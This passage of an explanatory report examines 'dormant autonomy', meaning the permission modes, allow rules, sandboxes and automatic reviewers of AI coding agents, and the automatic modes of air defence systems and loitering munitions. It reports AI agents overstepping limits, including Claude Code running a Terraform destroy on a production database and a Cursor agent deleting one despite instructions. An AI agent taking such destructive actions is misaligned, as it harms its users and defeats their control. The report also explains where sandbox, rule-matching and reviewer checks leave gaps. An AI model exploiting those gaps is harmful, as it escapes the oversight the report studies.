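# Dormant autonomy in AI agents and weapons: the settings that switch it on and who controls them

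## What a system can do, what it is allowed to do, and what it does

Dormant autonomy is independent action that a system can perform but its current setting forbids. It occurs in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with software tools, and in weapons that can select or engage targets by themselves. Many of these systems have a setting that limits how much they may do before a person has to approve. The organisation that uses the system can often raise that limit without otherwise changing the system. A system's autonomy therefore depends partly on a choice someone makes after the sale, which makes it harder to write rules for.

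Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a simple case. It runs commands on a programmer's computer, so if the programmer's passwords are enough to delete a company's database, the agent can delete it too. In Manual mode it pauses before most commands and waits for the programmer to say yes. The starting mode is one line in a settings file, and changing that line to `"defaultMode": "bypassPermissions"` removes the question. The first session in the new mode opens with a warning, in which the user accepts responsibility for whatever follows. After that, commands run at once, with a few exceptions such as an order to erase the user's home directory. The model, the tools and the passwords are the same as before. (Recent versions start by default in a third mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place.)

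Claude Code deleted a production database on 26 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the case of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who had let it run Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, recounts that the agent proposed Terraform's destroy command as a tidy way to clear some duplicates. He let it proceed, and the command wiped out two and a half years of course submissions, which Amazon's support staff recovered a day later. The agent is as skilled as before, but Grigorev no longer lets it run Terraform commands or write files. He now reviews every plan and types the commands himself.

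### Ability, permission and use

Ability (*A*) is the set of actions that a system, as delivered and connected, could take without a person's help. Permission (*P*) is the set of actions that the current setting lets it take without fresh human approval. Autonomy exercised in use (*U*) is the set of actions that it actually takes without approval. Normally, *U* lies inside *P* and *P* lies inside *A*. Dormant autonomy is the set of actions in *A* but outside *P*.

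Engineers also use "permission" to mean access rights, which are part of what a system can do because they determine what it can reach. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes access rights in an agent's "action space", along with its tools and the systems it can contact, and separately defines autonomy as how independently the agent acts. Amazon drew a similar distinction after an outage in December 2025 that press reports linked to Kiro, its coding agent. Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role, and a spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, so the fault lay in access control, not AI autonomy. The distinction is fair, but an overly broad access role increases what an agent could do if its settings were later changed to let it act more independently.

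A written instruction is a weaker control than a permission rule. Anthropic states that the Claude Code software, not the model, enforces permission rules. An instruction in the prompt influences what the model attempts, but not what the software allows. The software company PocketOS had instructed its agent, built on the coding tool Cursor, not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the production database anyway; nothing in the system blocked the deletion.

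An agent can do far less than it is able and allowed to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) introduced the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was around 42 minutes. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly, because its own measure running time and METR's measures task difficulty. The figures suggest that a gap existed but don't show how large it was. Deployment overhang is also broader than dormant autonomy, because it includes autonomy that is switched on but unused, as when a programmer turns off every approval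 prompt and then asks only for small repairs.

### Autonomy as a design decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they grade it by the role left to the user. To show that autonomy can change while everything else stays the same, they imagine an agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level, and give it the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

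At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. A *collaborator* splits the work with the agent, edits its plan and can take over any part of it midway. A *consultant* gives opinions when the agent asks, for instance on which strand of the literature to read more closely, but the agent plans and does the work, and the consultant cannot take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, and the approver may list beforehand the actions that require consent. At the highest level, the user is an *observer*, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

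In this scheme, an "operator" is a user who directs the work while the agent helps. From here on, this report uses the word in its ordinary, broader sense, for anyone who runs or supervises a system while it acts, including someone who only watches.

Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is separate from capability holds up well against examples. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, and a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day unattended. Others tie the two more closely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts Feng and colleagues with a 2023 taxonomy by Morris and colleagues, in which higher levels of autonomy arrive as capability grows. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that the less a person is there to correct errors, the less the agent should be able to touch. A monitor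 that only reads new legislation may run by itself, while an agent that writes to official records should wait for a person to trigger each step. This is sound advice, but it does not refute Feng and colleagues, because people can still choose imprudent combinations. In Claude Code, for example, the setting that removes the prompts does not take away any of the agent's passwords.

Feng and colleagues describe something close to dormant autonomy when they criticise company safety frameworks that test whether an agent can complete a risky task alone. Suppose one agent earns money unaided and another fails only because it must wait for a user's approval. A pass-or-fail test rates the second agent as safer, but the two pose similar risks because the user can give that approval with a single click.

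Their proposed test has a related difficulty. An evaluator first runs the agent with no user present, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The evaluator then assigns a level based on how much help the agent needed. An agent may fail the first round because it lacks the skill or because its setting makes it stop and wait for an answer. The evaluator would have to repeat the test at other settings to tell which.

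Their examples also place each product at one level, with Microsoft Copilot at the first and the coding agent Devin at the fourth. But the user of a product like Claude Code can go from approving each command to approving none, so its level depends on how it is configured.

### Capability levels and allowed levels

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues present a framework for the users' side of that choice. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, which has to decide how much independence to grant to many different agents. The framework gives each system two scores: a capability level, C1 to C5, for what the system can do, and an allowed autonomy level, A1 to A5, for what the organisation authorises.

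| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | Human role at the allowed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called | Performs one local task when a person calls it | "Hands on" |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with decisions | Advises; people carry out the actions | "Instructions on" |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes a defined task | Carries out a workflow under supervision, with approval, reversibility or other safeguards | "Eyes on" |
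| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps | "Mind on" |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation | Acts within policies that people authorised beforehand | "Mind off" |

Reviewers assess capability first, and the result caps the allowed level. A C3 system, for example, can go no higher than A3. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at a given allowed level is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

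One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can detect, diagnose and repair a gap in sequence from a single request, which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data downstream. The company could also run it at A2, where it would recommend repairs for people to make, and could move it between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability. A second system helps engineers who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It is C3, and it runs at A2 because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well is irreversible.

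In both cases the company has deliberately left one level of autonomy dormant. The company's own staff reported both cases and give no figures on whether the lower level prevented errors, so the cases show that an organisation can work this way, but not how much it gains by doing so. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) build on both schemes in *AI-GRACE*. They conclude that testing a language model alone cannot justify deploying it either as a read-only assistant or as an agent that changes operational records, because the same model can serve as both.

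### In, on and out of the loop

An older set of terms, common in writing about weapons, describes the same choices by the human's role. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot complete an action until that person decides. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces a similar progression for agents, from a human who decides, to one who approves certain actions, to one who oversees a whole fleet of agents and has a kill switch.

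The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" fit single actions better than whole systems. The approver described by Feng and colleagues is in the loop when the agent needs a login and at best on the loop for everything else. Their observer is only weakly on the loop, because the observer's only control is an off-switch. Safin and Balta use "observer" for someone who monitors and can intervene. The phrases also don't cover whether the person will catch a mistake. Grigorev knew the agent was about to run the destroy command and could have stopped it, but didn't because the agent's reason looked logical.

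### What dormant autonomy is not

Users sometimes discover that a model can do something nobody had thought to test, and until then no one could knowingly permit or forbid it. Dormant autonomy is known in advance because the vendor built and documented the switch. However, a setting as broad as bypass mode removes the approval prompt for nearly every action, including those nobody foresaw.

An update can enlarge *A* by adding a new ability, whereas a change of setting enlarges only *P*. Feng and colleagues hold that an agent certified by an outside body needs a fresh assessment if it gains a new tool for manipulating a database. Zheng and colleagues let an organisation raise or lower the allowed level without reassessing capability. This gives a workable test: if the earlier assessment of what the system can do still holds after a change, someone has changed a setting. Some updates don't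 fit neatly, because a vendor can use an update to change the default without changing what the system can do.

A backdoor is a way of triggering behaviour that is deliberately hidden from the system's owner. A dormant setting is described in the manual, and the deployer normally controls it. The distinction would be less clear if an outsider could add the setting without the deployer noticing, for example through a shared software project. Anthropic guards against this by having Claude Code ignore requests for bypass mode in a project's own settings files.

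### Why defaults matter

A default setting applies until the user changes it. When Anthropic studied Claude Code in early 2026, the product asked for manual approval by default, and newer users turned on full automatic approval in only about 20% of sessions. This is weak evidence that defaults limit how much autonomy people give an agent, because beginners may want the approval prompts and the study had no comparison group that started without them.

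Defaults also affect who takes the blame. If a product asks before acting and a user turns that off, the vendor can point to the user's decision. Amazon's defence of Kiro relied partly on its cautious default. But a cautious default can also lead to less supervision than a milder one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must click "approve" all day stop looking at what they approve. Some switch off the prompts altogether.

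Finally, the vendor can change the default for many users at once. When Anthropic made automatic review the default mode, users who had saved a different setting kept it, though those on some plans saw a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Most users who had never chosen a mode went from approving actions themselves to having a model approve them.

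## How autonomy settings work in AI agents

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes `rm -rf old-reports`, a shell command that permanently deletes a folder and everything in it. The folder is inside the project, existed before the session began, and has no copy elsewhere. So far the model has only requested the command, and the settings determine whether the software runs it.

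Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* distinguishes two kinds of control, permission modes and isolation. Permission modes determine whether an action runs and whether the user gets a prompt first, while isolation limits what the action can reach once it is running.

### Manual approval

In manual mode, the agent pauses for approval before most edits, shell commands and network requests, but it can read project files without approval. The programmer sees the command with a short description and picks an answer. "Yes" runs the command once. "No" ends the agent's turn, but if the programmer types a reason, the agent receives it and keeps working.

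The prompt shows the command but not its consequences, so this check depends on the programmer knowing what is in `old-reports`. Without a sandbox, an approved command has the programmer's full access to files and servers.

Some other answers do more than approve one command. "Yes, and don't ask again" stores an allow rule. "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which appears on many shell prompts, approves the command and hands later approvals to a model. The user can therefore raise the autonomy setting when answering an approval request.

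A mode called acceptEdits goes one step beyond Manual and lets the agent edit project files without asking. It also lets the agent run several shell commands, including `rm`, on targets inside the project, so the example command would run immediately. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends acceptEdits to people who review changes afterwards, for instance with version control, but version control can't restore a deleted folder it never tracked.

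### Allow rules

An allow rule names a tool and usually a pattern. For example, `Bash(rm *)` lets commands that start with `rm` run in the Bash shell without a prompt. Users can also write ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which block the action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. If a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud, a developer can't use an allow rule to permit the one that lists stored files.

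Once an allow rule exists, the software checks each command's text against a pattern, and no one reviews the command itself. A pattern that matches `rm draft.txt` can also match `rm -rf old-reports`. The software splits chained commands and checks each part, so a rule allowing one harmless command doesn't also allow a second command chained to it. But matching text is a crude way to control what commands do. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that the agent usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program.

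Saved rules also carry over between sessions. When the programmer answers "don't ask again" to a shell command, Claude Code writes the rule to a file in the project's repository and applies it to every later session there, so the rule can still be in effect months later. Permission to edit files, by contrast, lapses when the session ends.

In Claude Code, allow rules can't approve an `rm` command that the tool recognises as aimed at a critical path, such as the root of the file system, the user's home directory or the project folder. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running such a command. The check can miss some commands, and Anthropic says it doesn't replace operating system controls.

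### The sandbox

A sandbox lets a command run, but the operating system blocks anything the command tries to do outside a set boundary. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic, once it is on, commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but they can't reach an internet host until someone or something approves it. They can still read most of the computer, including any files with passwords and keys that the user hasn't listed for protection.

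The user can combine the sandbox with an "auto-allow" option, which runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt, even in Manual mode, because the sandbox is meant to limit the damage they can do. It doesn't protect `old-reports` in this example, because that folder is inside the project, where the sandbox permits writing. The operating system would have stopped the agent from deleting a folder elsewhere on the disk.

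When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent receives the error and may request to run the command again outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the programmer gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed", in auto mode a model decides, and in bypass mode the command runs without approval. A matching allow rule also approves the retry, so a rule that someone wrote to skip prompts can let a command run outside the sandbox. A strict setting turns these retries off.

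The sandbox has two other gaps. It covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools and any outside tool servers the user has connected run without it. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without the sandbox. Administrators can set the program to quit instead.

### The automatic reviewer

In auto mode, a second model handles approvals. The mode began as an opt-in preview, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and became the default in stages from August 2026.

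Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers in this mode. It decides the first tier immediately, using saved rules and a built-in list of read-only tools. The second tier is edits to files inside the project, which go through without review because the user can inspect them later. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the reviewer. Deleting `old-reports` is done with a shell command, so it goes to the reviewer even though the folder is inside the project.

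The reviewer works in two stages. A quick first pass produces a one-word verdict and errs toward blocking. If this pass flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic shows the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification can't sway the verdict. A separate check looks for planted instructions in the files and web pages that the agent reads.

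The reviewer has to determine whether the user authorised the particular action. By default, it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. "Tidy up the project" would probably not authorise the example command, but a message asking for the deletion of `old-reports` by name could. In a similar case from Anthropic's own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. The reviewer is supposed to block that. To clear such a block, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

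Users can also set limits by writing an instruction such as "don't push" in the conversation. The reviewer treats this as a reason to block the action, but the limit exists only in the transcript and can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee. The reviewer won't approve some actions even at the user's request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls these "hard denies" and gives sending code or secrets to an outside destination as the main case. To proceed with such an action, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

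When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. The user gets a notification and can approve the action by hand. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can't change these thresholds but can resume auto mode by approving the prompted action. If the reviewer returns no verdict, for example because of a fault, Claude Code denies the action.

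The same checks apply to work the agent delegates to helper agents. The reviewer examines the assignment, the helper's actions, and then its report. Claude Code ignores the helper's own mode setting if it is more permissive. The reviewer still allows some unsafe actions and blocks some safe ones, and Anthropic advises against using it in place of human review for sensitive operations.

Auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Switching it on therefore tends to increase how much autonomy the agent exercises, as well as how much it is allowed.

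### Bypass mode

In bypass mode, `rm -rf old-reports` runs without a prompt or a reviewer. Deny rules still block commands and ask rules still prompt the user, but allow rules have no effect. Users can switch to bypass mode only if they made it available when they launched the program. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also won't start in bypass mode with full system-administrator rights unless it detects that it is running in a sandbox.

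For a command aimed at a critical path, the prompt that remains in the terminal has a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Anthropic has Claude Code deny the command and let the agent continue. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies such commands immediately, without a prompt. In recent versions, a user can switch off even this protection with a variable called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. The update gave the agent no new ability, since it could already delete a home directory, but it raised the ceiling, the highest autonomy setting available in the product.

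Isolation is the main remaining protection in bypass mode, since almost nothing checks the agent's actions beforehand. Anthropic says to run the mode only inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure around the whole program. The built-in sandbox isn't enough, because it covers only shell commands. If the enclosure holds just a copy of the project, the example command destroys only that copy. But Claude Code doesn't require a container, so on an ordinary laptop this precaution is up to the user.

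### When no person is present

Agents also run from scripts, overnight or whenever someone submits new code, with nobody there to answer a permission prompt. Claude Code starts these runs in Manual mode unless the deployer picks another mode, and it denies every call that needs approval. The deployer can approve calls in advance with allow rules or supply a program that answers the requests. The dontAsk mode also denies calls that need approval, and it works in any session. Anthropic recommends it for automated pipelines in which someone has already listed the permitted commands.

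When Claude Code runs unattended in auto mode, a reviewer still checks its actions, but there is normally no person to take over after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic originally had Claude Code terminate the process at that point. As of November 2026, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also means that no number of blocks will by itself stop the run or bring in a person.

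In an unattended bypass run, Claude Code denies the few calls that would still have prompted someone, and the rest go ahead.

### Codex and other agents

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, lets the user choose a sandbox mode, an approval policy and a reviewer separately. The sandbox can be read-only, allow writing in the project ("workspace-write") or be turned off ("danger-full-access"). Codex can ask for approval before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to cross the sandbox boundary, or never. The reviewer is the user by default but can be a model.

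With workspace-write and approval at the sandbox boundary, Codex would normally run `rm -rf old-reports` without asking, because the folder is inside the boundary. Turning on automatic review doesn't change this. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". A model answers approval requests in place of a person, and actions that the sandbox already permits never reach it. Claude Code's auto mode would send the same deletion for review. Codex therefore checks less inside the project, but its sandbox is on by default and Claude Code's is off.

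The two reviewers also work from different evidence. Codex's reviewer gets tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

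Full Access removes the sandbox boundary, so most actions no longer trigger an approval request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents automatic review as an alternative to two unsatisfactory choices, frequent human approval and Full Access. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that the company rules out Full Access for its own staff with a file that lists the permitted sandbox modes. Some protection depends on labels rather than on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a call to a connected app always needs approval if the app's tool is labeled "destructive". This helps only if the tool's maker applied the label.

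Other coding agents have the same kinds of control with different defaults. In the command-line version of Cognition's Devin, each user decides whether to use the sandbox unless an enterprise administrator requires it. Some commands can be exempted, but Devin keeps a command inside the sandbox if it can't safely identify it.

The software company Snowflake's coding agent has a sandbox with a list, `allowedDomains`, of internet domains that commands may reach. The list starts empty, and Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* explains that an empty list allows every domain except those on a separate blocklist. Claude Code also has an `allowedDomains` list that starts empty, but its empty list means that no domain is approved in advance. An administrator who assumed that Snowflake's empty list worked the same way would unknowingly let commands reach any domain not on the blocklist.

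### More autonomy in the same mode

A user can greatly increase what an agent does without approval while leaving the mode unchanged, for example by adding an allow rule for an interpreter, the program that runs code in a language such as Python. Suppose the programmer has saved `Bash(python *)` to avoid approving every test. The agent can write a script that deletes `old-reports` and run it with `python tidy.py`, which matches the rule. A script can also install software, contact a server or start other shell commands. Anthropic calls such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command. OpenAI advises Codex users to permit a precise command, such as one that runs a project's tests, rather than `python` as a whole.

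Programs that launch other programs create the same problem. For example, `devbox run` runs other commands inside a prepared environment, so a rule that permits everything after it also permits `devbox run rm -rf .`, which tries to delete the current folder.

Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules when it enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves. For a programmer with the Python rule, switching from auto mode back to Manual therefore reduces the checking of Python commands. The reviewer checks them in auto mode, but in Manual mode the rule approves them without any review, while the status bar reads "manual mode on".

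Plan mode can be similarly misleading. It normally blocks edits until the user approves a written plan, but Claude Code doesn't enforce the block in terminal sessions where bypass mode is available. The model is still told to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts goes through without a prompt.

An agent's credentials determine what it can do with an approved command. If the stored key for a cloud service is read-only, a rule that permits the service's command-line tool lets the agent look at data. If the key belongs to an administrator, the same rule may let it delete servers. Claude Code has two protections for credentials, which work only if someone configures them. It can hide a credential from sandboxed commands, or it can let the agent use a password without holding it, by giving the commands a placeholder that a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real value in requests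 to approved hosts.

Network access has a similar effect. Codex's default sandbox keeps the network off, and one line in a configuration file, `network_access = true`, turns it on. The sandbox mode stays workspace-write, but a script that could only change local files can now send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. In Claude Code, bypass mode also lets sandboxed commands reach hosts that no one has approved, unless the user or an administrator has locked or blocked them.

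The modes below are Claude Code's as of November 2026 and those listed for Codex and Devin in OpenAI's and Cognition's current documentation. "Any user" applies only where an organisation has not restricted the choice.

| Mode | Human role | Default status | Who can select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Approves most edits, commands and network requests | Default for unattended runs and where auto mode is unavailable | Any user |
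| Claude Code: acceptEdits | Reviews file changes afterwards; approves most other commands | Off | Any user |
| Claude Code: plan | Approves a plan before edits begin | Off | Any user |
| Claude Code: auto | Gives direction; takes over approvals after repeated blocks | Default for most interactive sessions | Any user with a supported model, unless an administrator turns it off |
| Claude Code: dontAsk | Writes the rules beforehand | Off | Any user, at launch or in a settings file |
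| Claude Code: bypass | Answers a few remaining prompts | Off | A user who enables it at launch, unless an administrator blocks it |
| Codex: Default | Approves requests to cross the sandbox boundary | On | Any user |
| Codex: Auto-review | Can approve a denied action for one retry, subject to review | Off | Any user, in a configuration file |
| Codex: Full Access | No approval at a sandbox boundary | Off | Any user, unless an administrator's file excludes it |
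| Devin command line: sandbox | Decides at launch whether to use it | Optional | Any user; an enterprise administrator can require it |

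## How autonomy settings work in weapons

A weapon's autonomy setting usually governs one or two steps of an attack. Suppose Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system, is protecting an air base when an unidentified aircraft flies toward it. The radar first has to detect the aircraft. The computer or the crew then has to identify it, select it as a target, approve the shot and fire. After launch, an operator may still be able to abort.

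Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how Patriot's two modes divide these steps. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In both modes, the radar detects and classifies the object, and people add what they know from outside the system. At the approval step, Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the engagement, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

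US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets by itself. It counts as operator-supervised if a person can step in and stop it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) distinguishes the two by whether the target is chosen before a person activates the weapon, as with semi-autonomous weapons, or after. A heat-seeking missile steers itself to impact but is still semi-autonomous, because a person chose what to shoot at.

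### Air defence systems with selectable modes

An incoming missile can leave a crew too little time to decide, so many air defence systems have an automatic mode. The US think tank CNAS (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have human-supervised autonomous modes. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue*, list 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. They warn that many technical capabilities are not public, and that a technical description doesn't show what rules of engagement a crew follows.

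| System | Mode | What the mode leaves to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Manual | Firing, once the computer has recommended it |
| Phalanx | Automatic | Overriding the system |
| Aegis | Automatic | Setting conditions beforehand; taking back control |
| Patriot | Semi-automatic | Authorising every engagement |
| Patriot | Automatic | Halting an engagement or aborting a missile in flight |

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles that have got past a warship's other defences. In manual mode, the computer finds the target, classifies it as a threat and displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator decides only whether to shoot. In automatic mode, the computer also fires, checks whether it has destroyed the target and moves on to the next one.

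In the automatic cycle Watts and Bode describe, the search radar picks up an incoming missile at 10 miles, a second radar locks on at 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles. A missile flying just below the speed of sound would cover those last two miles in about ten seconds. General Dynamics' sales brochure, *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), lists a top rate of 4,500 shots per minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire. A crew can override the gun but has very little time to notice a mistake.

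The brochure also presents Phalanx as the only deployed weapon of its class that can do all of this autonomously. This is doubtful, because the French company Thales describes its Goalkeeper gun in much the same terms.

Phalanx's autonomy has also depended on the target. Phalanx could already engage missiles automatically, but early versions of its Block 1B upgrade needed a person to point the gun at small boats using optical sensors. People can also make mistakes in manual mode. In 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer locked onto and destroyed a US Navy aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing. According to Watts and Bode, a review board concluded that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

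Aegis coordinates a warship's radars and weapons. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as covering an engagement "from detection to kill" and being able to track more than 100 targets. Aegis can operate automatically against cruise missiles. Its crew controls the automation largely through "doctrine statements", which set the conditions that the computer program follows in a given tactical situation. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ship combat system manuals, also refers to entering doctrine by hand to adjust and select automated reactions.

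This kind of doctrine is a software setting, not a written policy. Like an allow rule in a coding agent, it lets a person decide in advance about a class of cases instead of deciding each time one arises. The crew can therefore change how much Aegis does by itself without touching a master switch.

The Ship Self-Defense System, another US Navy system, has a simpler set of modes. The training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes the system as normally displaying a recommendation to engage. In automatic mode, the system fires the weapons, jams the threat, launches decoys or does several of these at once.

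A US Army field manual lists two separate settings for Patriot: an engagement mode, which can be automatic or semi-automatic, and an identification mode, which can be automatic or manual. In principle, a crew could identify aircraft itself and let the computer fire. With both settings on automatic, the system could fire on a wrongly identified aircraft without any person having made a decision about it.

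One of the main contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic engagement mode from Safeguard, which the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Patriot works lower down, where there is more traffic and a greater chance of confusing one object with another. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. He also criticises the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few points at which to influence a decision short of stopping it.

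When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Patriot had the mode because Safeguard's logic was available and the mode might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Patriot therefore entered service with autonomy that only an instruction kept dormant. Later upgrades let it engage short-range ballistic missiles, which are too fast and complex for semi-automatic mode, and crews switched to automatic in combat in 1991.

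Launcher status is another control on Patriot. The system can stay in automatic mode without firing if its launchers are on standby. But as Hawley explains, once a launcher returns to ready status, the system can engage immediately. In automatic mode, an order to "bring your launchers to ready" therefore amounts to approval to fire, even though it may sound like preparation.

Other air defence systems divide the work between operator and machine differently. In Watts and Bode's account, the British Rapier's radar automatically distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and an operator then takes over to engage the target. By contrast, the head of India's defence research agency described its ballistic missile defence system as so automated that a person would be needed only to abort.

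### What "latent capability" means in loitering munitions

Loitering munitions are expendable uncrewed aircraft that can circle an area, look for a target with their sensors and destroy it by crashing into it. They may find a target long after launch and far from their operator, whereas air defences protect a place and usually face threats that are already approaching.

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 of these weapons, which at least 16 states had acquired. They classed three as mainly for use against radars, eight against armoured vehicles and 13 against people and unarmoured vehicles. For each, they recorded what public sources revealed about navigation, targeting and the operator's role. They started with material from manufacturers and defence ministries, then added news reports, other catalogues and social media. Native speakers helped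 them with Chinese and Russian material.

This evidence has serious limits. Bode and Watts had not used the weapons or observed them in testing, and some manufacturers and governments publish very little. Those that do publish may have reasons to mislead. A company can exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to attract buyers and play it down when the United Nations takes an interest. Even an accurate technical description wouldn't show how soldiers use a weapon, so Bode and Watts say they can't tell whether anyone has used the autonomous functions.

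All 24 weapons appear to have some automated or autonomous navigation. Most manufacturers advertise a human in the loop, and a majority of the weapons reportedly let the operator call off a strike. But Bode and Watts conclude that these weapons also seem to have a "latent capability" to find, choose, track and attack a target without further human input. If so, the weapons don't need the operator's approval to work, and the military could remove that step.

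They don't count how many of the 24 have this capability. Their closest figure is that at least eight appear to have some form of target recognition software, which they couldn't verify. Having this software doesn't prove that a weapon can attack alone, because it might only highlight objects for an operator to judge. DefendTex, the Australian maker of one of the eight, the Drone 40, has said that its systems will never attack without human authorisation. So the general conclusion about latent capability goes further than the evidence for individual weapons.

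Advertising language makes the number harder to estimate. The Israeli company Elbit calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but also says that it strikes targets designated by an operator. Under US policy, that would normally make it semi-autonomous, because a person chooses the target. Poland's Warmate has a "fully autonomous attack mode" that also takes over after a person has selected the target.

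In 2018, the Turkish company STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" for its Kargu-2 weapon. After a UN report in 2021 suggested that the weapon had attacked without human supervision in Libya, STM said that an operator carries out every strike and that autonomy is only for navigation. It still advertises automatic target recognition. Public documents don't show whether STM changed the weapon or only its description.

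Bode and Watts nevertheless have good reason to worry about unused capabilities. In a later essay for the International Committee of the Red Cross, they argue that no specific binding rule stops a military from using such a capability once it seems to offer an advantage. Operators under stress might also accept the system's suggestions too readily, which would weaken human control even if their approval were still required.

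### Three weapons with different ceilings

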